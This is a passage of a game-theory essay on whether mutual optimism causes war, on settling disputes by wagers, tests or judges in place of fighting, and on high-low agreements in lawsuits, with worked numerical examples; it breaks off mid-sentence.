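In a real crisis, the second country would attack. The first could refuse to fight back, but it would then be surrendering and would not keep 4/5 of the prize. Slantchev and Tarar hold that peace needs both sides' consent, because either side can end it. They remark that if war needed both sides' consent, as it does in Fey and Ramsay's model, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

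They also objected that Fey and Ramsay fix the terms of peace in advance, so a country gains nothing by holding out until its opponent gives way. Slantchev and Tarar changed this slightly. Suppose there are two possible situations, and only the second country knows which is the true one. In the first, the settlement is an even split and both countries prefer it to war. The second is the situation above, where the second country would rather fight than accept 1/5. Now let the first country gain an extra 5% of the prize if it stands firm and its opponent backs down. Standing firm risks a war in which the first country gets 25% of the prize instead of 80%, but it will stand firm if the chance of the second situation is less than about 8%. War then happens whenever the second situation is the true one.

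This objection seriously weakens the theorem as an account of international crises, where holding out often does earn better terms. It weakens the inference behind the theorem less, because a country still learns something from its opponent's willingness to fight. A model of war therefore needs to include a reason why the two countries can't act on what they learn.

### Gambling on a weak opponent

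Slantchev and Tarar argue that fighting happens because one side makes an offer that it knows might lead to war. In their model, one country proposes a division without knowing how strong its opponent is, and the opponent either accepts or fights.

In the usual example, the resource is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. A makes the offer. B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. B knows which, but A knows only that B is strong with probability q. A strong B expects a net 60 from fighting and a weak B expects 20, so each will accept any offer of at least that much.

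A can offer 60, which B accepts either way, and keep 40. Or A can offer 20. If B is weak, it accepts and A keeps 80. If B is strong, it fights, and A has a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 30 − 10 = 20. The low offer is therefore worth

80(1 − q) + 20q = 80 − 60q

to A, which is more than 40 when q is below 2/3. Slantchev and Tarar call this threshold k. In general it equals the difference between the strong and the weak opponent's chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the two sides' costs. Here that is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2).

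They call A optimistic when q is below k and B optimistic when it is strong. With these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic. If A is pessimistic, it makes the generous offer, and if B is weak, it accepts whatever A offers.

When B turns down the low offer, A learns that B is strong. A would now rather give up 60 than fight, so Fey and Ramsay would say that the two sides are not mutually optimistic when the war begins, and that only the rules of the game prevent a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a second offer would change B's behavior. If A always improved its offer after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too. A would then learn nothing from a refusal and have no reason to improve its offer. B can show that it is strong only if refusing carries a risk of war that a weak B would not take.

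The proposer can remain optimistic even after a refusal. Suppose B's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, and A thinks the three are equally likely. A's best offer is 15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A gets one more chance, A will offer 40, still hoping that B is not the strongest kind. If B is the strongest kind, it will refuse again and they will fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, answered that the result is close to a tautology. Slantchev and Tarar put the line between optimism and pessimism at k only because A starts making risky offers there. Using the bargaining range, a natural alternative, gives a different line. With the numbers above, A expects 60 − 40q from fighting and a strong B expects 60, which add up to more than 100 only when q is below 1/2. Suppose q is 0.6. A then expects 36 from fighting, so both A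 and a strong B would prefer a split of 38 for A and 62 for B to war. A still gambles on getting a better deal by making the low offer, because that offer has an expected value of 44.

Fey and Ramsay also noticed that in this model more optimism can mean less war. If A correctly believes that B is strong with probability 0.6, A's low offer leads to war 60% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, A is much more optimistic, but war follows only 10% of the time. The risk of war is greatest when A is barely optimistic enough to make the low offer.

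They also object that only A is uncertain. They argue that B can't be called optimistic if it knows the true odds, and that even slight uncertainty about A's strength breaks the exact match between optimism and war. This happens because a slightly stronger A will demand slightly more to show that it is stronger, and a weak B must sometimes fight to keep a weaker A from making the same demand.

In one of their examples, each country is equally likely to be weak or strong. Countries of the same type have even odds against each other, a strong country beats a weak one 75% of the time, and each country loses 5 by fighting. A country that knows only its own type puts its chance of winning at 37.5% if it is weak and 62.5% if it is strong. When a weak country meets a strong one, these estimates add up to exactly 100%, so neither is too optimistic. They still fight if the weak country makes the offer.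 It would have to settle for 30 to satisfy a strong opponent that recognised its weakness. If it demands just under 55 instead, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights. It expects 20 from that fight, so its average is about 37.5.

Fey and Ramsay tried several definitions of mutual optimism in models of this kind and found none under which it was both necessary and sufficient for war. They concluded that stronger countries are always more likely to fight than weaker ones, but that strength here is relative. A country with poor prospects may risk war because they are slightly better than its opponent might think.

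In a later paper they dropped the offers and let either side start a war alone. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, describe two countries that can each keep half of the prize in peace. Each has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden vulnerability. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. If war costs each side 10% of the prize, even a sound country expects only 55 − 10 = 45 from it, so both are pessimistic. Yet there is an equilibrium in which every sound country attacks. A sound country reasons that if its opponent is also sound, war will come anyway, so its own decision matters only if the opponent is vulnerable. In that case attacking is worth 65 − 10 = 55. War happens unless both are vulnerable, which is eight times in nine. (There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody expects an attack.)

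The version of Blainey's thesis that has survived the debate is weaker than the well-known one. In models with a common prior, private information about strength can lead to war, but usually because a country bluffs, gambles or fears an attack. In these models, two countries rarely both choose to fight based only on a comparison of their prospects.

### Optimism from different priors

Fighting between A and B is easier to explain if they have different priors and no private information. In Fey and Ramsay's original setting, with an even split as the settlement, A expects 70 from fighting and B expects 60, so both stand firm. Each knows that the other will stand firm but learns nothing from it, because each already knew how the other rated its own chances. Fey and Ramsay's proof fails here at the step that requires the two chances of winning to add up to one.

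Both sides stand firm under any settlement that gives A between 40 and 70, not only an even split. If the settlement gave A 80, A would take it and B would have to accept 20, which is the kind of imposed peace Slantchev and Tarar objected to. If B could refuse such a division, no fixed settlement would prevent fighting.

Fey and Ramsay accepted in 2007 that different priors can produce war in their setting. They also proved that any model in which countries share a prior but process information badly has a counterpart in which they reason correctly from different priors, and the reverse. The same actions are optimal in both versions. Fey and Ramsay preferred the version with a shared prior, in keeping with their defence of common priors, but called the choice largely a matter of taste.

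The no-war theorem still holds if countries make the mistake of ignoring some bad news, as long as they never rule out the truth and their information sets are *nested*. This means that if two sets of situations that a country might consider possible overlap, one contains the other. By the equivalence, the theorem also holds under some differences in priors.

Their example of a mistake that does cause war has three relevant situations. The first country would win in situation 2 and lose in 1 and 3, and situation 2 is one and a half times as likely as either of the others. In situation 2, the first country knows that it will win. In situation 1 it thinks the situation is 1 or 2, and in situation 3 it thinks the situation is 2 or 3, so in both it gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Its mistake is failing to rule out situation 2, which it would recognize. The second country knows only that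 the situation is one of the three, and gives itself a 4/7 chance, or about 57%. In situations 1 and 3, the two estimates therefore add up to about 1.17. If the settlement is an even split and each country loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, both will fight in all three situations.

The first country's information sets overlap here without one containing the other. If it also could not rule out situation 1 when in situation 3, its estimate there would fall to 3/7 and it would settle. The second country would then realise that it was fighting only in situations 1 and 2, where it usually loses, and would settle too.

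In Smith and Stam's model, two nations with different priors about the outcome of a war keep bargaining while they fight. Each battle gives both nations the same evidence, which brings their beliefs closer together.

A simple version shows how long this might take. Suppose A and B disagree about how often A would win a battle, and each treats that rate as A's chance of winning the war. A holds its view as firmly as if it had watched A win 8 battles out of 10, and B as if it had watched A win 3 out of 10. If they then fight n battles and A wins w of them, their estimates become

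(8 + w)/(10 + n) and (3 + w)/(10 + n).

After n battles, the gap between the two sides' estimates is 5/(10 + n), whoever wins them. If the cost of continuing to the end stays at 10 for each side, both can accept a fixed division once the gap falls below 0.2, which takes 16 battles. If A has won half of these, A now puts its chance of winning the war at about 61.5% and B puts A's chance at about 42.3%, so any share for A between 51.5 and 52.3 suits both. This is close to the even split that both rejected before the 16 battles.

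Battles can also end a war between countries with a common prior, as in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003). In that model, the opponents have private information about the balance of power, and they learn about it both from fighting and from the offers they make and reject, with the offers being more informative. If A and B differ only in their priors, they can't learn from each other's offers, because each already knows what the other believes. They need evidence from outside the negotiation, and in Smith and Stam's model they get it by fighting.

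Each side also expects the evidence to move the other's estimate toward its own. In the simple version, A thinks it will win about 80% of the 16 battles, a result that would raise B's estimate of A's chances from 30% to about 61%. B thinks A will win about 30% of them, which would lower A's estimate from 80% to about 49%.

### Optimism about the bargaining itself

The economist Muhamet Yildiz studied how this expectation affects negotiations in which the parties cannot fight and the only harm from failing to agree is delay. In his models, chance determines who makes each offer. The parties disagree about who will get to make offers, which matters because the party making an offer has the stronger position.

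With two rounds of bargaining, optimism causes delay. Suppose the resource is worth 100 today and 90 tomorrow, and tomorrow's offer is final. Whoever makes that offer can keep the whole 90, because the other party gains nothing by refusing. A thinks it has an 80% chance of making the offer, and B thinks its own chance is 70%. Waiting is therefore worth 72 to A and 63 to B. These add up to 135, so they can't agree on how to divide 100 today.

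One might expect optimism about many future rounds to make things worse. Yildiz proved the opposite in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003): if the parties will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. Suppose there is no final round, the resource loses a tenth of its value with each delay, and A and B keep their 80% and 70% for every round to come. Write a and b for what each expects at the start of a round, as a percentage of what the resource is then worth. The party making the offer has to give the other just enough to stop it waiting, so

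a = 0.8(100 − 0.9b) + 0.2(0.9a)

b = 0.7(100 − 0.9a) + 0.3(0.9b).

This gives about 55.2 for a and 48.3 for b. Today, waiting is worth 49.7 to A and 43.4 to B. The total is 93, so both prefer some division of the 100 to waiting, and they agree at once.

The reason is that making tomorrow's offer is no longer worth much. B will be as confident tomorrow as it is today, and will refuse any offer worth less than what it expects to get later. A foresees this, so it expects to gain little from making tomorrow's offer, and B reasons the same way about A. Let y be the amount by which the two probabilities add up to more than one, and let δ be the fraction of the resource that survives a round's delay. The values that the two parties place on waiting then add up to δ(1 + y)/(1 + δy) of the resource. This is less than one whenever delay destroys any of the resource, however optimistic the parties are.

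The number of rounds doesn't have to be infinite. With the same numbers and a final round, A and B will hold out for the final round if it is at most three rounds away. If it is four rounds away, waiting is worth about 52 to A and 46 to B, so they settle immediately.

In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz let the parties learn from experience who tends to make the offers, and optimism can then cause long delays. Suppose A and B will learn by tomorrow which of them will make every offer from then on, and that party will get the whole 90. A thinks it will be A with probability 80%, and B thinks it will be B with probability 70%, so waiting is again worth 72 to A and 63 to B. They put off the agreement because each expects the other to realize it was wrong.

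In the full model the parties learn gradually, and they could work out at the beginning the date on which they will settle. If they learn slowly enough compared with the cost of delay, they settle on the first day. However fast or slowly they learn, they will wait a long time if they are patient enough.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how long the disagreement will last. A party has reason to wait only if it expects its opponent to correct a mistaken view soon, and when both parties expect this of each other, they both wait.

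The first result does not guarantee that A and B will avoid war. Their fighting values of 70 and 60 come from what they think would happen on the battlefield, and being stubborn in negotiations does not reduce them. But the second result partly applies. If a military trial next month would settle who is stronger, both might prefer waiting for it to fighting now, since each expects the trial to confirm its own view.

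### Evidence from wars and naval battles

Whether mutual optimism causes war is difficult to test because nobody can observe what governments really believe. After a century of research, historians still disagree about whether Germany's leaders expected a quick victory in the west in 1914. A test would also need evidence of what governments believed in crises that did not lead to war, and their archives usually contain less about those crises.

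Some researchers have therefore looked for secrets that should make an opponent overconfident. A state that doesn't know about its rival's secret ally will tend to overestimate its own chances. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) found that states with secret alliances were involved in more conflict than states without them. Brian Lai (2004) found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilized secretly. Both results fit the theory, but a government that already intends to attack has good reasons to seek secret allies and mobilize secretly, and it would be more likely to go to war even if its opponent weren't overconfident.

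David Lindsey's study does not need to measure beliefs, because admirals in the age of sail could often avoid a battle by sailing away. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) reproduces the study's summary. Suppose one fleet has 20 ships and the other has 15, and both are free to leave. The admiral with 15 will stay only if he knows something that makes up for the missing ships, such as that his gunners are better trained. The number of ships should therefore not predict the winner when both fleets choose to fight, but it should when the smaller fleet is trapped and has to fight regardless of what its admiral knows.

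Under Fey and Ramsay's premises, there would be no battles by mutual choice, since either fleet could always leave. In Lindsey's model, a fleet that tries to leave may be caught. An opponent that stands and fights is probably stronger than it looks, but the larger fleet still has a reason to attack, because the opponent may instead be weak, run, and be caught.

Lindsey reports that visible strength did not predict victory in the battles that both sides could have avoided. He uses the battles with a trapped fleet to rule out the explanation that ship counts and similar indicators are poor measures of strength. If they were, they would fail to predict the winner in those battles too.

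The study supports the idea that commanders considered what they could infer from an enemy's willingness to fight. It is less direct evidence about wars between states, since the admirals had no territory to divide and no offers to make. It also points toward private information rather than different priors. If the admirals had known the same facts but held different opinions about them, the fleet that looked stronger should usually have won. Secret alliances and mobilizations are private information too. In all these cases, one side could in principle have ended the other's optimism by showing what it knew, but A and B cannot do this.

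## Dividing the stakes by a wager

A and B can't change each other's minds by sharing more information, but they can still make use of their disagreement. Suppose they can hold a test that does little damage, such as a contest between small parts of their armies, and each side thinks it is as likely to win the test as the fight. They agree that the winner of the test will take the whole resource. A then expects 80 and B expects 70, compared with 70 and 60 from fighting. Each expects to gain 10, which equals the losses it would have suffered in a fight. Assume for now that the loser will honour the result.

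Drawing lots for an indivisible prize works in a similar way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that two states would both prefer a costless lottery to a war with the same odds. He compared this to a contract dispute in which the parties choose binding arbitration because it costs less than going to court and gives them about the same chances.

Unlike Powell's states, A and B disagree about the odds. A would accept only a lottery that gave it at least a 70% chance, and B only one that gave it at least 60%, so no lottery with known odds would satisfy both, just as no fixed division would. Both can accept the test because they also disagree about its odds.

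This argument holds however much A and B dislike risk. Fighting leaves A with 90 if it wins and −10 if it loses, while the test leaves it with 100 or 0. A thinks its chance of winning is 80% either way, so the test is the same gamble with 10 added to both outcomes, and anyone who prefers more to less will choose it. The same is true of B.

A also prefers the test to the fight whatever it infers from B's willingness to take the test. If A lowers its estimate of its chances of winning to 60%, the test is worth 60 to it and the fight only 50.

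### How much disagreement a wager needs

Few tests will match the fight exactly, so consider any proxy event to which A gives probability a and B gives probability b. If the event happens, A takes the whole resource, and if not, B does. A expects 100a and B expects 100(1 − b), which add up to

100(1 + a − b).

Fighting is worth 130 to the two of them by their own estimates. If one side can also make a fixed payment to the other, the wager can be at least as good as fighting for both when a − b is at least 0.3. At exactly 0.3 it is only as good, and above that both can gain. In the notation used earlier, where p and r are the two sides' estimates of their own chances in the fight and c and d are their costs as fractions of the resource, the condition is

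a − b ≥ p + r − 1 − (c + d).

A's and B's probabilities for the outcome of the fight differ by 0.5, but a smaller disagreement about the proxy event is enough for both to prefer the wager to fighting, because avoiding the fight saves them 20.

The agents can bet on an event unrelated to the fight. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that next summer will be dry, and B thinks there is a 25% chance. If A takes the resource after a dry summer and B takes it after a wet one, A expects 60 and B expects 75. That is 10 less than A needs to prefer the wager to fighting, and 15 more than B needs. If B also pays A 12.5 regardless of the weather, A expects 72.5 and B expects 62.5, and both prefer the wager to fighting.

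B must be able to afford the payment, though, because after a dry summer it loses the whole resource and still owes 12.5. If B has nothing else to pay with, it could instead let A keep part of the resource after a wet summer, but this reduces the amount at stake. A would need to keep at least 25, and B would give up at most 20, so they could not agree on this wager.

When the disagreement is larger, the two sides can bet only part of the resource. Take the harvest from the earlier examples, with A putting the chance of a good one at 80% and B at 30%. If A's share is S larger after a good harvest than after a bad one, the two sides' expectations add up to 100 + 0.5S. This total must be at least 130, so S must be at least 60. They could agree that A gets 91 after a good harvest and 11 after a bad one. A then expects 75 and B expects 65, and whoever loses the bet still gets part of the harvest.

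### Risk and unrelated events

A bet of the whole resource on this harvest would give each side the same odds as the fight, so the argument about risk still applies as long as the harvest doesn't affect them in other ways. But if they live off the harvest, A would win the resource when it already had plenty and lose it when it was hungry, so it might not want the bet if it disliked risk. The same bet would work as insurance for B, which would win the resource when it was hungry.

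Risk matters more when the wager's odds differ from the fight's. With the bet on the summer, A has a 60% chance of ending up with 112.5 and a 40% chance of 12.5. If it fights, it has an 80% chance of 90 and a 20% chance of −10. Suppose A values each unit beyond 90 half as much as the earlier ones. The fight is still worth 70 to A, but the wager is worth about 66, so A would rather fight. Even if B paid 15, the most it would be willing to pay, the wager would be worth only 67.5.

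If A and B disagree about many unrelated events, they can reduce the risk by betting a little on each. Suppose they find 100 events like the harvest, each of which A thinks is 80% likely and B thinks is 30% likely, and bet one unit of the resource on each. If both treat the events as independent, A expects to win 80 units, with a standard deviation of 4, and B expects to win 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Both would find this much safer than a single bet of all 100 units. But if A's way of making forecasts is bad, it will probably lose most of the bets, even though the events are unrelated. If A takes this possibility seriously, it should see more risk than the calculation suggests.

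### Simulated and small-scale wars

One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, proposed tests that would resemble the fight more closely. Two AIs that want to go to war could agree on a procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real war in 1% of the universe, and commit beforehand to accept the result for everything else.

If the costs of a war are proportional to its size, a war over 1% of the resource would cost A and B 0.1 each instead of 10. But the other 99% depends on the result, so each side has as much reason to send its whole army as in a full war. The war will stay small only if A and B can limit their forces and check that both keep to the limit.

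A simulated war avoids this problem, and A and B could run it a thousand times and divide the resource in proportion to their wins. A expects to win about 800 runs and B expects to win about 700, so each side's expected share is the same as with a single run. If the uncertainty comes from luck in battle, each side will also be nearly sure of getting roughly the share it expects. If A's 80% instead means that it is 80% sure its army is better and would always win, every run will have the same winner, and repeating the simulation will not reduce the risk.

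#### When the test reveals secrets

Another participant suspected that agents who know too little about each other to avoid a war might also refuse to exchange the information that a test requires. Simulating the war requires knowing both sides' weapons and plans, and fighting a small war reveals them. The first participant proposed that the agents agree on a procedure for checking a claimed advantage and promise the claimant a larger share in advance if the check succeeds.

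Suppose A and B disagree only about whether B has a secret weapon. Both think B would win 70% of the time with the weapon and about 14% of the time without it. B knows it has the weapon, but A thinks there is only a 10% chance of this, so A gives itself an 80% chance of winning. They agree to send in an inspector. If the weapon is real, B gets 65 and A gets 35. If not, B gets 20 and A gets 80. B is sure of getting 65, which is better than the 60 it expects from fighting. A expects 75.5, which is better than the 70 it expects from fighting. If B's acceptance convinces A that the weapon is real, A then expects only 35 from the contract, but this is still better than the 20 it would then expect from fighting.

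The inspector should report only whether the weapon exists and works, since B may need it against other rivals. A should sign before the inspection, because otherwise it could use what it learns to look for a countermeasure. But a third participant pointed out that merely mentioning an advantage reveals information. A might delay signing while it searches for the weakness that B must have found. The possibility of bluffing with fake weapons, such as wooden missiles in a parade, also came up in the thread. A small war would expose these more reliably than an inspection.

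B may prefer to keep its best weapon out of the test. In the original example, if A still gives itself an 80% chance in the test, the wager can work as long as B gives itself at least 50%. B can therefore hold back a weapon that accounts for up to 20 percentage points of its chances. At that limit, B would expect 50 from the test and would need another 10 from A to match what it expects from fighting, and 10 is the most A would pay.

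#### When the sides dispute whether the test is fair

The same calculation applies if B thinks the test is unfair. B might say that a one-day battle ignores its larger reserves, which would help it in a long war, and give itself only a 50% chance in the battle. The wager is then just possible. A and B don't have to agree that the test resembles the war. If each thinks the test suits it better than a real war would, they disagree more about the test than about the war, and a wager is easier to arrange. A wager is difficult to arrange when each thinks the test favours the other. If both give themselves a 60% chance, a − b is only 0.2, and no payment would make both prefer the wager.

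Simulations have a further problem when the sides have different theories of how wars work, because a simulator has to be built on some theory. If it is built on A's, both sides may be able to work out that A will win most of the runs, and once they agree on that, they have nothing to bet on. They will instead argue about which simulator to use, and they are no more likely to agree on that than on a division. A small real war doesn't require anyone to choose a theory. So for A and B, whose disagreement comes from their priors, a real contest or an unrelated event may often be a better basis for a wager than a simulation.

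### Bets on what a judge would conclude

A and B could also bet on a judge's opinion. In *Of arguments and wagers* (LessWrong, 2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a scheme for settling arguments before a judge who has little time. Alice and Bob disagree about, say, the minimum wage, and both want to convince Judy. They bet on what she would conclude if she heard them out.

Suppose each person will risk $2 to win $1 by betting that he can convince Judy. She accepts both bets and makes a dollar whoever wins. If her time to hear the argument is worth $100, she asks each of them to risk $200 to win $100. If both accept, she is paid to hear the argument. Otherwise she keeps adjusting the bets until the odds they will accept nearly meet, and she can adopt those odds as her own without hearing the argument. The stakes have to be high enough to matter, because people will accept terrible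 odds on a few cents if it helps them persuade her.

For A and B, Judy would be an expert who could study both armies and decide who would win. Suppose each side thinks it is as likely to convince her as it is to win the fight. Betting the whole resource on her verdict is then worth a combined 150 to them before her fee, and fighting is worth a combined 130, so they could pay her up to 20 and still do no worse than by fighting.

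Who collects the gain from a disagreement affects whether the parties want to resolve it. In Christiano's scheme the judge collects it, so Alice and Bob have a reason to do more research or consult someone else before they go to her. If A and B bet directly with each other, each expects to profit from the other's mistake, and neither wants the other to correct it.

The scheme becomes more useful when a question is too complicated for the judge to examine as a whole. Either side can challenge any claim the other makes along the way, and they bet on that claim too. Christiano's example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America. If Bob gives a false figure, Alice can bet against it, and they can break the question down into countries, then regions, and eventually the trees on one hill, which Judy can check. Bob can foresee this, so he should not be willing to bet much on a lie.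 Judy benefits from all this checking but does very little of it herself.

Christiano would replace the money with points that stand for minutes of the judge's attention. If there are N similar claims to bet on, he suggests putting no more than about 1/√N of the points on each, or about a tenth if there are 100 claims. With larger bets, the outcome would depend too much on luck.

A commenter objected that the odds would depend on which side was richer and better able to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them will risk as much as the judge's time is worth. Two parties who are prepared to go to war would usually risk that much. The same commenter worried that two experts might cooperate to mislead the judge, and Christiano agreed that the scheme depends on someone arguing for the truth. Such cooperation is less of a danger when the experts are A and B, since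 one loses whatever the other gains from the verdict.

Secrets are a bigger problem because A can challenge what B tells the judge only if A hears it. B therefore cannot cite its secret weapon without describing it to the side it may have to fight. If B tells only the judge, nobody can show that B is lying. B could leave the weapon out of its case, but this lowers its chance of winning the argument, and the wager can compensate for that only up to a limit.

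The parties may also disagree about how closely the judge's verdict would match the outcome of a fight. A might be sure that it would win a war but doubt that it could explain why. The condition on a and b then applies to their estimates of what the judge will conclude. Christiano anticipated disputes over wording. The judge learns facts during the argument, but she has to interpret each claim as she would have understood it at the start. If A claims that it "would win", it can't later defend the claim by defining winning as holding a border town for a day.

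### When neither side knows what the other believes

So far A and B have known each other's estimates. If they don't, each may be able to get better terms by misstating its own. For example, A could claim to be more confident about the fight than it is and ask for a larger side payment.

Eliaz and Spiegler studied this problem for bets in general. They show that an obvious scheme can miss bets that both people would want. In this scheme, each person guesses whether an event will happen, and if only one of them is right, the other pays a fixed sum. Suppose one thinks the event is 80% likely and the other thinks 60%. Both guess that it will happen, so no money changes hands, although a bet at 70% would have suited them both.

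In one way, private beliefs hinder betting less than private valuations hinder an ordinary sale. A seller always wants to overstate how much he values the goods, and a buyer always wants to understate his own valuation. Someone who doesn't yet know which side of a bet he will take has no consistent reason to lie in one direction.

How far this helps depends on how easily the bettors can tamper with the result. In *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2007) model bets that only one party can tamper with. One of their examples is a fashion retailer and a supplier who disagree about next season's demand. Suppose only the retailer will learn the actual demand, so they have to bet on the size of its order, and ordering the wrong quantity costs the retailer 10 whether demand is high or low. If more than 10 depended on the bet, the retailer would choose its order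 to win the bet and ignore demand. The supplier knows this, so the stake cannot exceed 10. If one of them puts the probability of high demand at 80% and the other at 30%, they can jointly expect to gain at most 5.

They can get all of this gain with an auction. Each makes a sealed bid for the right to receive 10 from the other if the order is large. The higher bidder wins the right and pays its bid, which the two split equally. Suppose each thinks the other's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best bid is then four-thirds of what the right is worth to the bidder. The party at 80% values it at 8 and bids about 10.7, and the party at 30% values it at 3 and bids 4. Bidding more than the right is worth makes sense because the winner gets half its bid back and the loser may have to pay the 10. After the auction, the winner expects to gain about 2.7 and the loser about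 2.3.

Eliaz and Spiegler proved that the auction works for every distribution of priors when the retailer's costs of tampering are the same in both states. The more these costs differ, the fewer distributions allow any mechanism to secure the whole gain, and none do if tampering is free in one state. Suppose a wrong order still costs the retailer 10 when demand is high but only 1 when demand is low. The supplier can now bet up to 10 on high demand, but the retailer can bet only 1 on it, because with more at stake it would place a large order even if demand were low. Nearly all the possible gain therefore comes from bets in which the supplier backs high demand. This makes the supplier the buyer, who wants to understate how likely it thinks high demand is, and the retailer the seller, who wants to overstate it.

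Their 2009 paper extends the result to bets that both parties can influence. It also considers bets on what a third person will do. Neither bettor can then change the result alone, so the stakes can be as large as they like, and they can use some of their expected gains to give the third person a reason to act differently in the two states. (The model leaves out the possibility that one of them secretly bribes the third person.)

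The limit on stakes matters for A and B because, with their estimates of 80% and 30% for a good harvest, A's share had to differ by at least 60 between a good harvest and a bad one. If either side could rig the result for less than that, the bet would fail.

Eliaz and Spiegler also assume that people who refuse to bet go without the gain. If A and B refuse, they fight, and neither knows what the other expects from fighting. So their result doesn't guarantee that A and B will agree on a side payment, and either might hold out for too much, as a proposer does when it gambles that its opponent is weak. A test that mirrors the fight largely avoids this. If the winner takes everything, each side saves its own cost of fighting, whatever it believes about its chances. If both know these costs, neither can get better terms by exaggerating its confidence.

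## Contingent contracts in lawsuits and company sales

So far A and B have had to look for an event to bet on, but people in a lawsuit already have one, because they disagree about what the court will decide. Courts will usually enforce a contract whose terms depend on that decision. Companies also use contingent contracts when a buyer and a seller disagree about what a business is worth, and lawsuits over these contracts show how they can go wrong.

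### A floor and a ceiling on the verdict

In the summer of 2004, a truck driver looking for his dropped phone ran into the back of Delbert Sanders's pickup at 65 miles an hour. The driver and his insurer admitted fault but disputed how badly Sanders had hurt his back. They offered $500,000, Sanders demanded $1.3 million, and the talks failed. Before the verdict, both sides signed a contract that guaranteed Sanders at least $300,000 and capped his award at $1.5 million. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, so the defendants paid $1.5 million.

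Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, use this case to introduce *high-low agreements*. The defendant pays the low figure if the verdict is below it, the high figure if the verdict is above it, and the verdict itself if it falls between them. In Sanders's agreement, the high figure was $200,000 above his last demand and the low figure was $200,000 below the defendants' last offer. He could therefore get more than he had demanded if the jury believed him, and the defendants could pay less than they had offered if it believed them.

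When both sides are confident of winning, a trial already works like a bet with the whole award as the stake. These contracts make the stake smaller, although one plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Prescott and colleagues complained that they turn a court case into a bet.

### How much to leave at stake

Suppose A sues B for 100, and the court will award either all of it or nothing. A gives itself an 80% chance of winning, and B puts A's chance at 30%. Prescott and colleagues work out how far apart the high and low payments should be if both sides dislike risk. The answer is

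gap = ln(A's odds ÷ B's odds) ÷ (a + b),

where the odds are each side's odds that A will win, and a and b measure how much A and B dislike risk.

The formula gives the gap at which the two would stop raising the stake. A will be richer by the gap if it wins than if it loses, so winning one more unit is worth less to it, and it bets as if its odds were 4 × e^(−a × gap). B will be poorer by the same amount if it loses, so losing one more unit matters more to it, and it bets as if the odds were 3/7 × e^(b × gap). Both gain from a slightly larger bet while A's figure is higher than B's. They stop when the figures are equal, and solving for the gap gives the formula.

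If a and b are both 0.02, each side is cautious enough to accept about 28 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. A's odds are 4 and B's are 3/7, so the ratio is about 9.3 and its logarithm about 2.23. Dividing by 0.04 gives a gap of about 56. They might agree that B will pay 81 if A wins and 25 if A loses. The formula doesn't determine the low payment, so they have to bargain over it.

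If A and B agreed about the odds, the gap would be zero, as in an ordinary settlement. If each disliked risk half as much, the gap would be about 112, which is more than the award, so they would want to raise the stakes. Prescott and colleagues leave contracts that raise the stakes out of their model, partly because they might break gambling laws. Ancient Hindu law apparently taxed bets on lawsuits to raise money for the courts. They also leave out contracts between pessimists, which would pay A more for losing than for winning and so give each side a reason to sabotage its own case.

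### Who signs high-low agreements

An insurance company let Prescott and colleagues search its records of about 46,000 disputed claims, mostly from car accidents and other injuries, that closed between 2004 and early 2009. The two sides discussed a high-low agreement in 935 of these claims and signed one in 246. The average high was about $161,000 and the average low about $44,000. Of the 246 claims, 99 went to trial or arbitration. About two-thirds of those ended with a payment between the limits, while the low and the high each applied in 15%.

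The model predicts that high-low agreements will be most common where the outcome is hard to predict and going to trial is cheap. The researchers estimated each claim's legal costs from similar cases, and measured its unpredictability by how much the insurer changed the sum it had set aside to pay the claim. The odds that the parties would at least discuss a high-low agreement, as opposed to going to trial without discussing one, were five to nine times as high for unpredictable claims with low legal costs as for predictable claims with high legal costs.

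Most of this difference seems to come from unpredictability, which supports the part of the formula about risk. The part about disagreement is harder to test because nobody recorded what the litigants believed. Still, litigants who only wanted to avoid risk would have settled completely, and these litigants let an average of about $117,000 depend on the result. Either different priors or private information could explain that.

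High-low agreements are much more common in New York's summary jury trials, which are short and used mostly for car accident claims. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, collected records of 2,748 cases from late 2009 to 2015 and found that 83% had a high-low agreement or a cap on damages. Nearly all these trials were binding, with no appeal, which may be one reason litigants wanted protection from an extreme verdict.

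The agreements were most common, at 88%, when the parties disputed only the amount of damages. The figure was 63% when they had already fixed the amount and disputed only who was at fault. The lower figure makes sense because fixing the amount already limits what the defendant can lose.

### A bet that needs a trial

High-low agreements make trials less risky, so they can lead people to go to trial when they would otherwise have settled. Suppose a trial costs A and B 5 each, less than the 10 that each would lose in a fight. Given their dislike of risk, A would accept any settlement above 53.8 to avoid an ordinary trial, and B would pay up to 58.5, so they could settle at 56.

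Now suppose they sign the agreement that pays A 81 if it wins and 25 if it loses. After legal costs, A values a trial on these terms as much as a certain 58.7, and B thinks it is as bad as a certain loss of 54.1. Both prefer it to settling at 56. No other settlement would be acceptable to both, since A now wants at least 58.7 and B will pay at most 54.1. They therefore go to court and spend 10 that they could have saved by settling.

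Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, prove a more general version of this result. In their main model, the award can be any amount, and each side's beliefs about it follow a bell curve with the same spread but a different average. The best contract combines a fixed payment with a share of whatever the court awards. Let D be the difference between the two averages, and let R be the total amount the two sides would pay to remove the risk of an ordinary trial. Before legal costs, the trial is worth D − R to them jointly without a contract, and with the best contract it is worth

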